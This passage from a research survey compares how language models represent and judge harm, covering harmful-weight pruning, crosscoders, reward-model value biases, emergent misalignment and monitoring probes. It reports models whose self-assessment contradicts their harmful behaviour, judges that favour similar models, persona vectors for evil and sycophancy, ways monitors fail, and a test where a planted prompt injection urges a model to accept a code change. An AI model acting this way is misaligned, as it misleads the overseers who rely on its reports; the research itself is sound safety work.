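The foundations concern what a model represents when it reads about a wrong, but producing harmful text could work differently. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They identified weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero.

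Removing 0.0005–0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion) sharply reduced harmful output and left most other abilities largely intact. Removing weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with the set for trivia questions. Removing random weights of similar size had no comparable effect.

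The models have partly separate directions for different wrongs but seem to rely on some of the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful text. These findings are compatible because many distinct concepts can feed into one later process. Models with these weights removed could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers, which is further evidence that recognising harm is separate from producing it. However, removing the weights did not prevent emergent misalignment, a kind of harmful output that depended on a different small set of weights.

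Orgad and colleagues found this sharing within each model, which doesn't show that Llama and Qwen share anything with each other. The weights for harmful output were also much harder to separate from the rest in base models than in models with safety training. Across OLMo 3 checkpoints, a clear separation that didn't depend on refusals appeared only once the model began learning from preferences between pairs of answers. If safety training creates much of this organisation, similar results in two model families may come from similar training methods rather than from a concept both learned from public text.

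### One dictionary for two models

Studies of moral foundations can only find the concepts that researchers choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. For any given token, nearly all the fᵢ are zero. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0) for violence, (0, 1) for chemistry and (0.6, 0.8) for bombs. The activation (3, 4) could be violence at strength 3 plus chemistry at strength 4, or bombs alone at strength 5. The sparse autoencoder favours the second description because only one feature is active.

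Yu and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders to break the foundations down further. In one Llama model, the features closest to the care direction included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. The features matched the moral directions best in the middle layers of Llama models but in the early or late layers of Qwen models. This could be a real difference between the families, or it could come from the autoencoders, which different teams trained on different data.

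A crosscoder avoids that problem by learning one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single strength f but two directions, one for each model, and the features have to reconstruct both models' activations on the same text. The relative length of a feature's two directions,

R = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

indicates which model uses it. A feature with R = 0.5 is equally important in both, while one with R close to 1 belongs almost entirely to model A.

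Crosscoders are biased towards shared features, because a feature that serves both models reduces the error for both at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, showed this bias on artificial data made from 2,048 known concepts, about 5% of which belonged to only one model. The crosscoders consistently learned those concepts later than the shared ones. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of 0.89, so each retained some connection to Qwen.

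*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports another possible sign of the bias. A crosscoder for a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model classified 18,940 features as shared, but for many of them, the two models' directions had a cosine near zero. The paper takes this as a sign that crosscoders overestimate what models share, but that argument works only if the two models use the same coordinates. Otherwise, even a feature they really share would usually have a near-zero cosine, for the same reason that raw harm directions don't match across model families.

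Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution is to divide the dictionary in advance. Of its 131,072 features, 5% can reconstruct only model A, 5% can reconstruct only model B, and the remaining 90% serve both. Training minimises

|x_A − x̂_A|² + |x_B − x̂_B|² + α × L_aux

where x_A is model A's activation and x̂_A is its reconstruction from the A-only and shared features, and likewise for B. The last term revives features that have stopped activating, with α set to 0.03. An exclusive feature receives no training signal from the other model's errors, so nothing pushes it to become shared.

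They trained this crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, using equal amounts of web text and chat. The models have different tokenizers, so they matched up the text first. If one model read "1989" as a single token and the other read it as "198" and "9", they paired the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9".

The researchers chose the 90% setting, so it doesn't measure how much the two models have in common. Each exclusive section has room for about 6,550 features, and training will fill most of it whether or not the models differ in that many ways.

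To check the exclusive features, Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a separate test. They fitted a linear map between the two models, translated a feature's direction with it, and steered the source model with the original and the other model with the translation. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, compared the replies to prompts such as "Tell me something" and rated how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is

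6 − similarity

so a score of 5 means that the effect did not carry over at all.

### Values found in only one model

The clearest feature exclusive to Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. In Llama, a feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority. Both features had the maximum exclusivity score, and steering with either had almost no effect in the other model. They also seem specific to one country, because when Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with them on prompts about other countries, the models started writing about the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness.

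Some of these features appeared more reliably than others. The table shows which appeared in a standard crosscoder and in versions that reserved 1%, 3% or 5% of the dictionary for each model.

| Feature | Standard | 1% | 3% | 5%, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending abroad (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
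| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |

Only the broad Communist Party feature appeared in every run. Whether the narrower ones appear depends on the size of the exclusive section and the random seed, so a feature's absence from one run is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright concerns in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted works but mostly made up the text. They had not expected this feature, but earlier research had led them to look for the political ones. The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature,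 but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it is hardly an independent example.

Calling a feature "exclusive" to one model means that the other lacks a matching representation, though it may still know about the subject. Llama, for example, can discuss the Chinese government's positions. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for following those positions, that this direction has no linear counterpart in Llama, and that it affects what Qwen writes. Similarly, a model can understand copyright law without having a separate mechanism for refusing requests on copyright grounds. Developers' rules plausibly differ on both matters, but the study didn't trace where either feature came from.

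### Traits that carried over

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared part of the dictionary to translate character traits from Llama to Qwen. They started with persona vectors, which are directions that make a model behave as if it had a certain trait. They found Llama's vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour without using the crosscoder. For each one, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the same features' Qwen directions:

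v_Qwen = (w₁d₁ + … + w₁₀d₁₀) / (w₁ + … + w₁₀)

Each weight w is the cosine between the feature's Llama direction and the persona vector. The result is then rescaled to the length of the original vector.

| Trait | Highest cosine with any feature | Llama, own vector | Qwen, translated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.35 | Dark, nihilistic replies | Manipulative, predatory replies |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Invented Nobel Prize winners | Invented Nobel Prize winners |
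| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Excessive agreement and flattery | Excessive agreement and flattery |

All three traits carried over in recognisable form, although evil differed somewhat between the two models. No single feature was close to any of the persona vectors, so each trait seems to be a combination of features. The features closest to the evil vector covered torture and sadism, manipulation and exploitation, attempts to get round safety measures, and elaborate dramatic prose. The dramatic-prose feature was also among the ten closest to the hallucinating vector, so both vectors may partly represent playing a role.

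The features closest to the sycophancy vector included emotional language about narcissistic people, sarcastic exaggeration, blog-style writing and assistant greetings. Few of these resemble flattery, but together they produced it in Qwen.

These results suggest that the shared features have similar effects in unrelated models, but the evidence consists of sample replies, with no scores and no random vectors for comparison. The evil result is also less surprising if Qwen has features for torture and manipulation, because pushing it along both should produce nasty text even if nothing in Qwen corresponds to Llama's evil direction as a whole. A useful control would be to translate ten features for other unpleasant subjects, such as disease and war, and see whether they also make Qwen's replies predatory.

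### Exclusive features that may not be exclusive

Most features in the exclusive sections don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. A random sample of those with the maximum exclusivity score included features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and marriage customs in Qwen, though both models surely represent all of these concepts.

In one published example, a feature for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The judge correctly rated these effects as completely different, which gave the feature the maximum score. But Qwen's reply looks more like a bad translation than a missing concept. A high score shows only that one linear map failed to reproduce a feature's effect in the other model, which could happen for many reasons.

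The same problem affects the features most relevant to harm. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's exclusive features and 351 of Llama's as potentially important for safety. The table shows the largest categories.

| Subject | Exclusive to Qwen | Exclusive to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
| Hacking | 51 | 35 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 141 |
| Drugs | 22 | 14 |
| Medical misinformation | 16 | 10 |
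| Hate speech | 14 | 22 |

Llama's section also contains 96 violence features, which should not be there if such features were really exclusive to Qwen. The crosscoder may have stored some shared concepts twice, once for each model, since its training objective does not prevent this. In tests on artificial data, where the truly exclusive concepts were known, dividing the dictionary recovered more of them but usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra errors because they see the method as a way to find candidates, which researchers must then verify. The political features look more likely to be exclusive, since neither model's exclusive section contained a counterpart to the other's.

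The duplicates could also reflect a real difference between the models. Llama and Qwen refuse similar requests, but Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that they may do so through different internal mechanisms. For example, one model might have a single feature for weapons where the other has separate features for guns and explosives. A simple check would be to run both models on the same passages and compare when their violence features are active. If a Qwen feature and a Llama feature are active on the same passages, the crosscoder has probably split one shared concept in two. If no Llama feature or small group of features matches the Qwen one, the models probably divide up violence differently.

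## Whether critics and policies agree on what is wrong

A critic influences a policy only through its verdicts, such as a score, a label or a choice between two answers, whether or not Llama and Qwen divide up violence in the same way. Verdicts are easier to compare than activations because comparing them doesn't require a mapping between the models. The comparison can also show whether an internal difference has any practical effect.

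### How a language model becomes a critic

Many critics are reward models, and most reward models start out as language models. To turn one into a reward model, developers replace the output matrix W, which scores every possible next token, with a single row w, the scalar head, and have the model read a prompt together with a complete answer. The reward is

r = w · h

where h is the last layer's activation at the final token. A linear probe makes the same calculation, but here training adjusts the layers below as well as w.

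The training data consist of pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the better answer. Training reduces

−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the better answer gets a reward of 2 and the worse one gets 0.5, then σ(1.5) = 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. With the rewards the other way round, the loss is 1.70. The formula contains nothing about harm, so a reward model's notion of harm has to come from the labelled pairs or from the language model it started as.

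A Llama-based critic may score a policy from another model family or one that is also based on Llama. In the second case, the two share most of what they learned from raw text. If the base model determined what counts as wrong, critics with different bases would still disagree after identical training, and a critic and a policy with the same base would respond alike to harmful material.

### Love and freedom

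*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and others on Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had used this method on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. In that study, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

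Christian and colleagues also compared groups of words, using lists that psychologists have validated for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals (such as success, ability and freedom), and communion covers relationships (such as love, family and friendship). Across 27 versions of the prompt, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in 27 versions that asked for the worst thing ever, whereas a model that favoured certain words regardless of the question would have ranked them higher both times.

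The difference is moderate. Of their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based critics had on average five communion words (such as "love") and no agency words (such as "freedom" and "opportunity"). The Llama-based critics had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A similar test with words for five moral foundations gave a less clear result. Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did as answers to "the greatest thing", and ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. This order reliably reversed for "the worst thing" only with care words. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both questions, which looks more like a preference for the words themselves than a difference in values. Care is also the foundation closest to harm, so it would be a natural place to look for disagreement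 between critics about harm.

The lean towards agency or communion was there before reward training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the same nouns, both in the chat models and in the base models. They also worked out what reward would turn one chat model into the other. In theory, for a token with probability p in the first model and q in the second, that reward is proportional to log(q/p), apart from a constant. But this gives huge values to tokens that neither model would ever write, so they used

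½(p + q) × log(q/p)

A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 has a weighted score of 0.48. One that rises from a billionth to a millionth has a much larger log-ratio (6.9 against 1.6) but scores only about 0.000003.

In the comparison from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. This doesn't contradict the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is about how models represent things. Llama and Gemma could arrange love and freedom identically in activation space and still give them different probabilities.

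Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two chat models, using the same data and settings. When they trained on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start. It narrowed early on but never closed, and it stopped changing about a third of the way through training. With a separate dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More pairs narrowed the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to offset most of the difference between Llama and Gemma.

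Even that many pairs may not be enough for other models or methods. Reward models based on Qwen, which lean towards communion even more than Gemma's do, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. In another team's work, there was still a large gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models after more than 630,000 pairs. But that team's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

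This is good evidence that critics trained on identical preference data can end up with different values, but it leaves open whether they disagree about harm. Love and freedom are both good things, and a critic can score either one higher and still give a bomb recipe a very low score. Christian and colleagues accept that preference training effectively teaches models to avoid harmful content. The difference might matter when love and freedom conflict, such as when a user wants help planning a dangerous but legal solo expedition. A critic that scores freedom higher might reward a useful plan, while one that scores love higher might reward an attempt to talk the user out of going. One-word answers can't show whether critics differ in this way.

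### The same harmful pairs, two kinds of model

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tests the other half of the prediction, that a critic and a policy with the same base respond alike. Puri and Prakash took two strong reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one on Qwen3-8B, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the label favoured the harmful answer. The harmful answers were plausible. One said there is usually no need to rush a two-year-old to a hospital after a first seizure with a fever.

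They used the same pairs to train two versions of each of the two underlying language models. They trained one version to imitate the harmful answers and the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice, seven of them absent from the training data. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer.

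| Base and training topic | Language model, before | After imitation | After DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model never favoured the harmful answer. Afterwards it nearly always did (95.5% in this table, 97.6% in another). The language models changed much less. DPO had a large effect on Llama but hardly any on Qwen.

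The columns measure slightly different things. For a reward model, favouring an answer means giving it a higher reward. For a language model, it means giving the answer's words a higher average probability, which also depends on how predictable the wording is. That is probably why the untouched language models favoured harmful advice in about a quarter of pairs. When Puri and Prakash had the fine-tuned language models write answers to general questions, the imitation versions produced misaligned ones 1.2–8% of the time and the DPO versions never did. So the 71.2% figure doesn't mean that the Llama model had started giving bad advice in most conversations.

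The critic and the policy also differed in their training. Before this experiment, the reward models had learned from 26 million preference pairs, so they shared a base model with the language models but not most of their later training.

The activations of the reward model and the language model changed in opposite ways. In the Llama-based reward model, the average angle between the final-token activations for a sound answer and a harmful one fell from 27.6° to about 3.5°. In the Llama language model, DPO increased it from 19° to between 51° and 56°. One likely reason is that a reward model's score depends entirely on one activation, while DPO spreads its training signal over every token in the answer.

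The fall in the angle was not enough by itself to make the reward model favour harmful answers. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained another copy on pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labelled as the better one. This copy's angle also fell, to 4°, but it scored the harmful answer higher in only 9.5% of test pairs.

The models differed in whether sound or harmful answers lay closer to w, the weight vector of the scalar head. Since the reward is r = w · h, where h is the activation, it is positive when the angle between h and w is less than 90° and negative when it is more. In the original Llama-based reward model, sound answers averaged 77.9° from w and harmful ones 92.8°. After politeness training, sound answers were still closer, but by only 1.2°. After harmful training, harmful answers were closer by 1.1° to 1.4°. A relative shift of less than 3° therefore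 separates a critic that rejects most bad advice from one that scores it above sound advice.

The training reversed only part of what the critic had learned about harm. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, its score fell from 96.3% to 89.8% after financial training and to 85.3% after medical training. On pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the critic favoured the harmful answer 37% of the time after financial training and 17% after medical training. Both versions seem to have learned to prefer plausible bad advice, but they still mostly rejected more obvious harm. The problem could therefore easily go unnoticed on a standard benchmark.

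Both reward models came from the same developer, and almost every result comes from a single training run. Even so, the critic and the language model responded differently to the same harmful data, although they shared a common base.

### Acting harmfully and judging oneself harmful

A single model can both act and judge, so both roles could share one notion of wrongdoing. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on six narrow kinds of harmful data, which made it harmful more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then showed each version descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled.

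The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Better behavior doesn't explain the second group's choices. When Weckauff and colleagues took the worst of ten answers to each test question, the versions trained on bad security and legal advice gave harmful answers to 97% and 92% of questions, and the insecure-code version to 65%.

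In another test, each model had to pick its own answer from a pair. The insecure-code model recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones, while the financial model recognised 99% of its very harmful ones. The same split appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, but it was smaller.

Weckauff and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations. For each model, they computed a direction for harmful behaviour from the difference in activations between harmful and harmless answers. They computed a direction for self-assessment in the same way, using answers in which the model rated itself misaligned or aligned. The cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero in every fine-tuned model, and a probe for one did not reliably detect the other.

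This would allow a model to act harmfully without judging itself harmful, but it can't explain why only some models do, because the directions were also nearly at right angles in the financial model, where behaviour and self-assessment matched closely. Directions from two very different kinds of text would often be nearly at right angles anyway. Because the activations came from the models' own replies, the self-assessment probe may also have partly detected the words or numbers a model used to rate itself. Weckauff and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

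A harmful-behaviour probe from one fine-tuned model performed above chance in all the others, and self-assessment probes did better. All six models share a base, so this fits the earlier evidence that fine-tunes inherit their internal layout. A developer could therefore have a probe that works across a set of related models, even though the models' reports about themselves are right in three of six cases.

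The six models also rated the harmfulness of answers on a scale of 1 to 5. All of them, including those that described themselves as aligned, rated harmless answers too high and harmful answers too low. Any rater that drifts towards the middle of the scale would do the same, so the ratings are not evidence that the two groups have different notions of harm. They better support the conclusion that what a model says about itself can differ from what it does, even though the same weights produce both.

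### How to measure shared mistakes

If sharing a base doesn't guarantee agreement, having different bases doesn't guarantee independence either. Two accurate models agree on most items simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about whether they fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this:

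CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two safety classifiers label ten answers as safe or harmful, and each gets eight right. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both to be wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68. Their actual agreement depends on how many mistakes they share.

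| Mistakes in common | Same label on | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 6 of 10 | −0.25 |
| 1 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 0.375 |
| 2 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The accuracy is 80% in every row, but in the last row the second classifier catches nothing that the first one missed.

Goel and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, for which the full formula also takes account of how confident each model is. If models 1 and 2 give option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), then

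observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

The calculation of chance agreement uses each model's average probability for the correct option instead of its accuracy. It assumes the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong options.

Nine language models judged free-text answers from 39 others to 8,707 exam questions, marking each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, as measured by CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation comes from accuracy, since better models resemble good judges more, but it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions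 (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves, but it can happen without any such preference. If the judge makes the same factual error as the model that wrote the answer, it will mark the answer as right. For example, a critic that wrongly treated a drug dose as safe would approve dangerous advice from a policy that made the same mistake, even if both had an excellent concept of harm.

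### Do better models fail together more?

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in instruction-tuned models.

CAPA also depends on confidence. If two identical models give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question, their observed agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This equals the chance level, so their CAPA is 0. If they instead gave one option a probability of 1 every time, and were wrong on a fifth of the questions, their CAPA would be 1. More capable models might therefore score higher partly because they are more confident. But Goel and colleagues saw similar trends with other measures, so confidence is unlikely to fully explain the trend.

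*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate was also higher for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. The paper notes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may be more likely to choose them. Two good models could therefore make the same mistake because it is the most reasonable one, rather than because they share a blind spot.

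According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), CAPA counts some coincidences as similarity when one wrong option is especially tempting, because its chance level is calculated as if wrong answers were spread evenly. Suppose two unrelated models each get half of a set of four-option questions right and otherwise always choose the same tempting option. They agree half the time, but the formula gives an expected agreement of only 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 0.33, so CAPA is 0.25 when it should be 0. The paper's own measure ignores cases where both models are right. It multiplies the probability that both are wrong by the probability that they then give the same answer. After correction for chance, it gives lower values than CAPA.

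This problem doesn't arise for safety verdicts, because with only two labels there is only one way to be wrong. But these studies used questions with agreed answers, so we can't tell from their exam results whether more capable critics increasingly miss the same harmful answers.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites two other studies from 2026. One found that judges over-endorse answers from models whose behaviour is more entangled with their own. The other found that judges favoured their own answers even when given objective criteria, and that using several judges reduced this bias without removing it.

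### Safety classifiers on the same answers

Safety classifiers from different developers often disagree about the same text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran three classifiers on five language models' answers to harmful questions, with and without supporting documents. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 between Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Google's ShieldGemma agreed less with both, at 0.47 and 0.48. The table shows the percentage of answers that each classifier flagged as unsafe.

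| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Assault | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| All subjects | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

The agreement scores and overall flag rates imply that each pair of classifiers disagreed on about 10–16% of answers. These rates are low only because all the classifiers passed most answers as safe. Llama Guard and WildGuard disagreed on more than two-fifths of the answers that at least one of them flagged.

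Two classifiers that ranked every answer identically would still disagree on some if one had a lower threshold for flagging. If Llama Guard flagged the worst 14.1% of answers and WildGuard the worst 19.6% on the same ranking, they would differ on 5.5%, a little over half of their actual disagreement. But a shared ranking with one threshold per classifier cannot explain ShieldGemma's results, because ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers than Llama Guard about fraud and cyberattacks and far more about assault and chemical weapons.

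ShieldGemma's verdicts on fraud may reflect the four policies it checks, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None is specifically about fraud, so its model may represent fraud well without using that information in its verdict. Overall, the three classifiers agree with each other about as well as WildGuard's human annotators did on harmful answers, though the two comparisons used different items.

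Hate speech shows a similar pattern. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on identical sentences, each combining a target group with a hateful phrase. According to a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than about those defined by class, education or interests. Verdicts about Christians also varied widely. Perhaps the systems agree most about the groups that developers' rules and public discussion cover most thoroughly.

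Differences in policy can't explain all the disagreement, because models disagree even with the same written instructions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models from different developers, including Claude, Gemini and Llama models, judge the same GPT-4o-mini answers using the same criteria. On questions about violence and other overt harms, the judges' safety verdicts matched 92% of the time, and agreement beyond chance was 0.60. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, the verdicts matched 74% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was −0.04, no better than random labeling.

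Most of the judges called nearly all of the advice safe, so they would often have agreed by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead called most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. This looks more like a different view of what an AI system should do than a failure to notice something. The judges agreed more on violence, but that may also overstate how far they share a concept of harm. Most of those answers were refusals or standard disclaimers, and the judges could agree about many of them just by recognising a refusal.

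Instructions can matter more than the model that follows them. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026), seven safety judges labelled 563,216 prompts and answers, and their overall agreement beyond chance was only 0.23. Jeon and colleagues kept an item only if every judge called the answer safe or at least five called it harmful, and discarded the other 45% as too contested.

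The lowest reported agreement between any two judges was 0.033, between StrongReject and Claude Judge. Both run on Claude Haiku 4.5, but StrongReject's instructions focus more on whether an answer complies with the request. The highest was 0.668, between SorryBench, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and AILuminate, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a single model can give almost unrelated verdicts under two definitions of harm, while models from different developers can largely agree under similar ones. Disagreement between two safety classifiers is therefore weak evidence that they represent harm differently, unless both were meant to apply the same definition.

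## Monitoring one model with another

A developer who wants to catch a policy's harmful outputs has to choose a monitor and what it reads. A text monitor, such as WildGuard, is a second model that reads the policy's output and classifies it as harmful or harmless. A replay probe reads a second model's activations while that model processes the policy's text. A native probe reads the policy's own activations from the run that produced the text.

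Suppose the policy is a Llama model and the second model is Gemma. A text monitor or a replay probe only requires Gemma to recognise harm in Llama's text. Sameness of readout is enough for this, because Gemma may use a direction that has no counterpart in Llama. A native probe requires a readable signal inside Llama and doesn't involve Gemma. Sameness of translation matters only when someone fits a probe in one model and uses it on another model's activations.

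A probe moved to another model without a map can fail completely. In the quarter-turn example, the first model's probe gives the second model's three original harmful requests scores of 1.4, 3.4 and 3.6 and gives the three harmless ones the same three scores, so its AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5.

*CHORD* (2026) reports a similar failure in real models. The researchers trained three kinds of detector for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) on Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B, whose activations have the same width. Each detector worked well on the model it was trained on but performed close to chance on the other two. The paper concludes that the detectors learned rules specific to one model, but they would also have failed on a copy of the same model with rotated activations.

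*HalluWord* (2026) describes a way to fit the missing map for models that answer questions about images. The researchers run the policy's answers through the model that has the probe, pair the two models' activations word by word, and use ridge regression to fit a map from the policy's activations to the other model's. The policy's answers need no hallucination labels. Once the researchers have the map, they no longer need the second model, because they can apply the probe to the policy's mapped activations. Tsatsos found that the map is usually unnecessary when the policy is a fine-tune of the model that has the probe.

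### What the original run adds

Native activations should be most useful when the text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. If a user writes "I think the author is in the wrong" and the model agrees, the transcript doesn't show whether the model would have agreed if the user hadn't given an opinion.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) built two tests around this problem. In the first, models read forum posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, with and without a hint from the user at one answer. The monitor received only runs in which the model gave the hinted answer, and had to predict whether the answer would have been different without the hint. In the second, the model reviewed a proposed code change. The data it retrieved contained a prompt injection, a planted instruction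 to accept the change because a human had already approved it. The monitor had to predict whether the model would otherwise have rejected the change. The models answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning.

Each monitor was a small set of extra weights attached to the policy and active only after the policy had answered. It could draw on every layer and token of the finished run without altering it. To check that such monitors can detect something absent from the text, Oldfield and colleagues either added a fixed random vector to the policy's activations or subtracted it. The monitors learned to distinguish the two cases.

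The main comparison used three altered replays of each run. The first paraphrased the input. The second kept the exact words but quoted the whole conversation inside a single user message. The third kept both the words and the chat format but added an opening system prompt stating that this was a replay. Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested a separate monitor on each version, always to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives the AUROC on the forum posts.

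| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased replay | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Conversation quoted in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay with system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

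The original run's AUROC was 0.004 to 0.014 higher than the best replay's, though for Gemma-4-12B the difference was within the margin of error. On the code task, it was about 0.01 higher in both models tested. Oldfield and colleagues left out the two larger models, which accepted nearly every change or rejected nearly every change. A gain of 0.014 is small, but not negligible when AUROC is already about 0.96. In Qwen3-32B, it meant roughly a third fewer pairs in the wrong order than with the best replay monitor.

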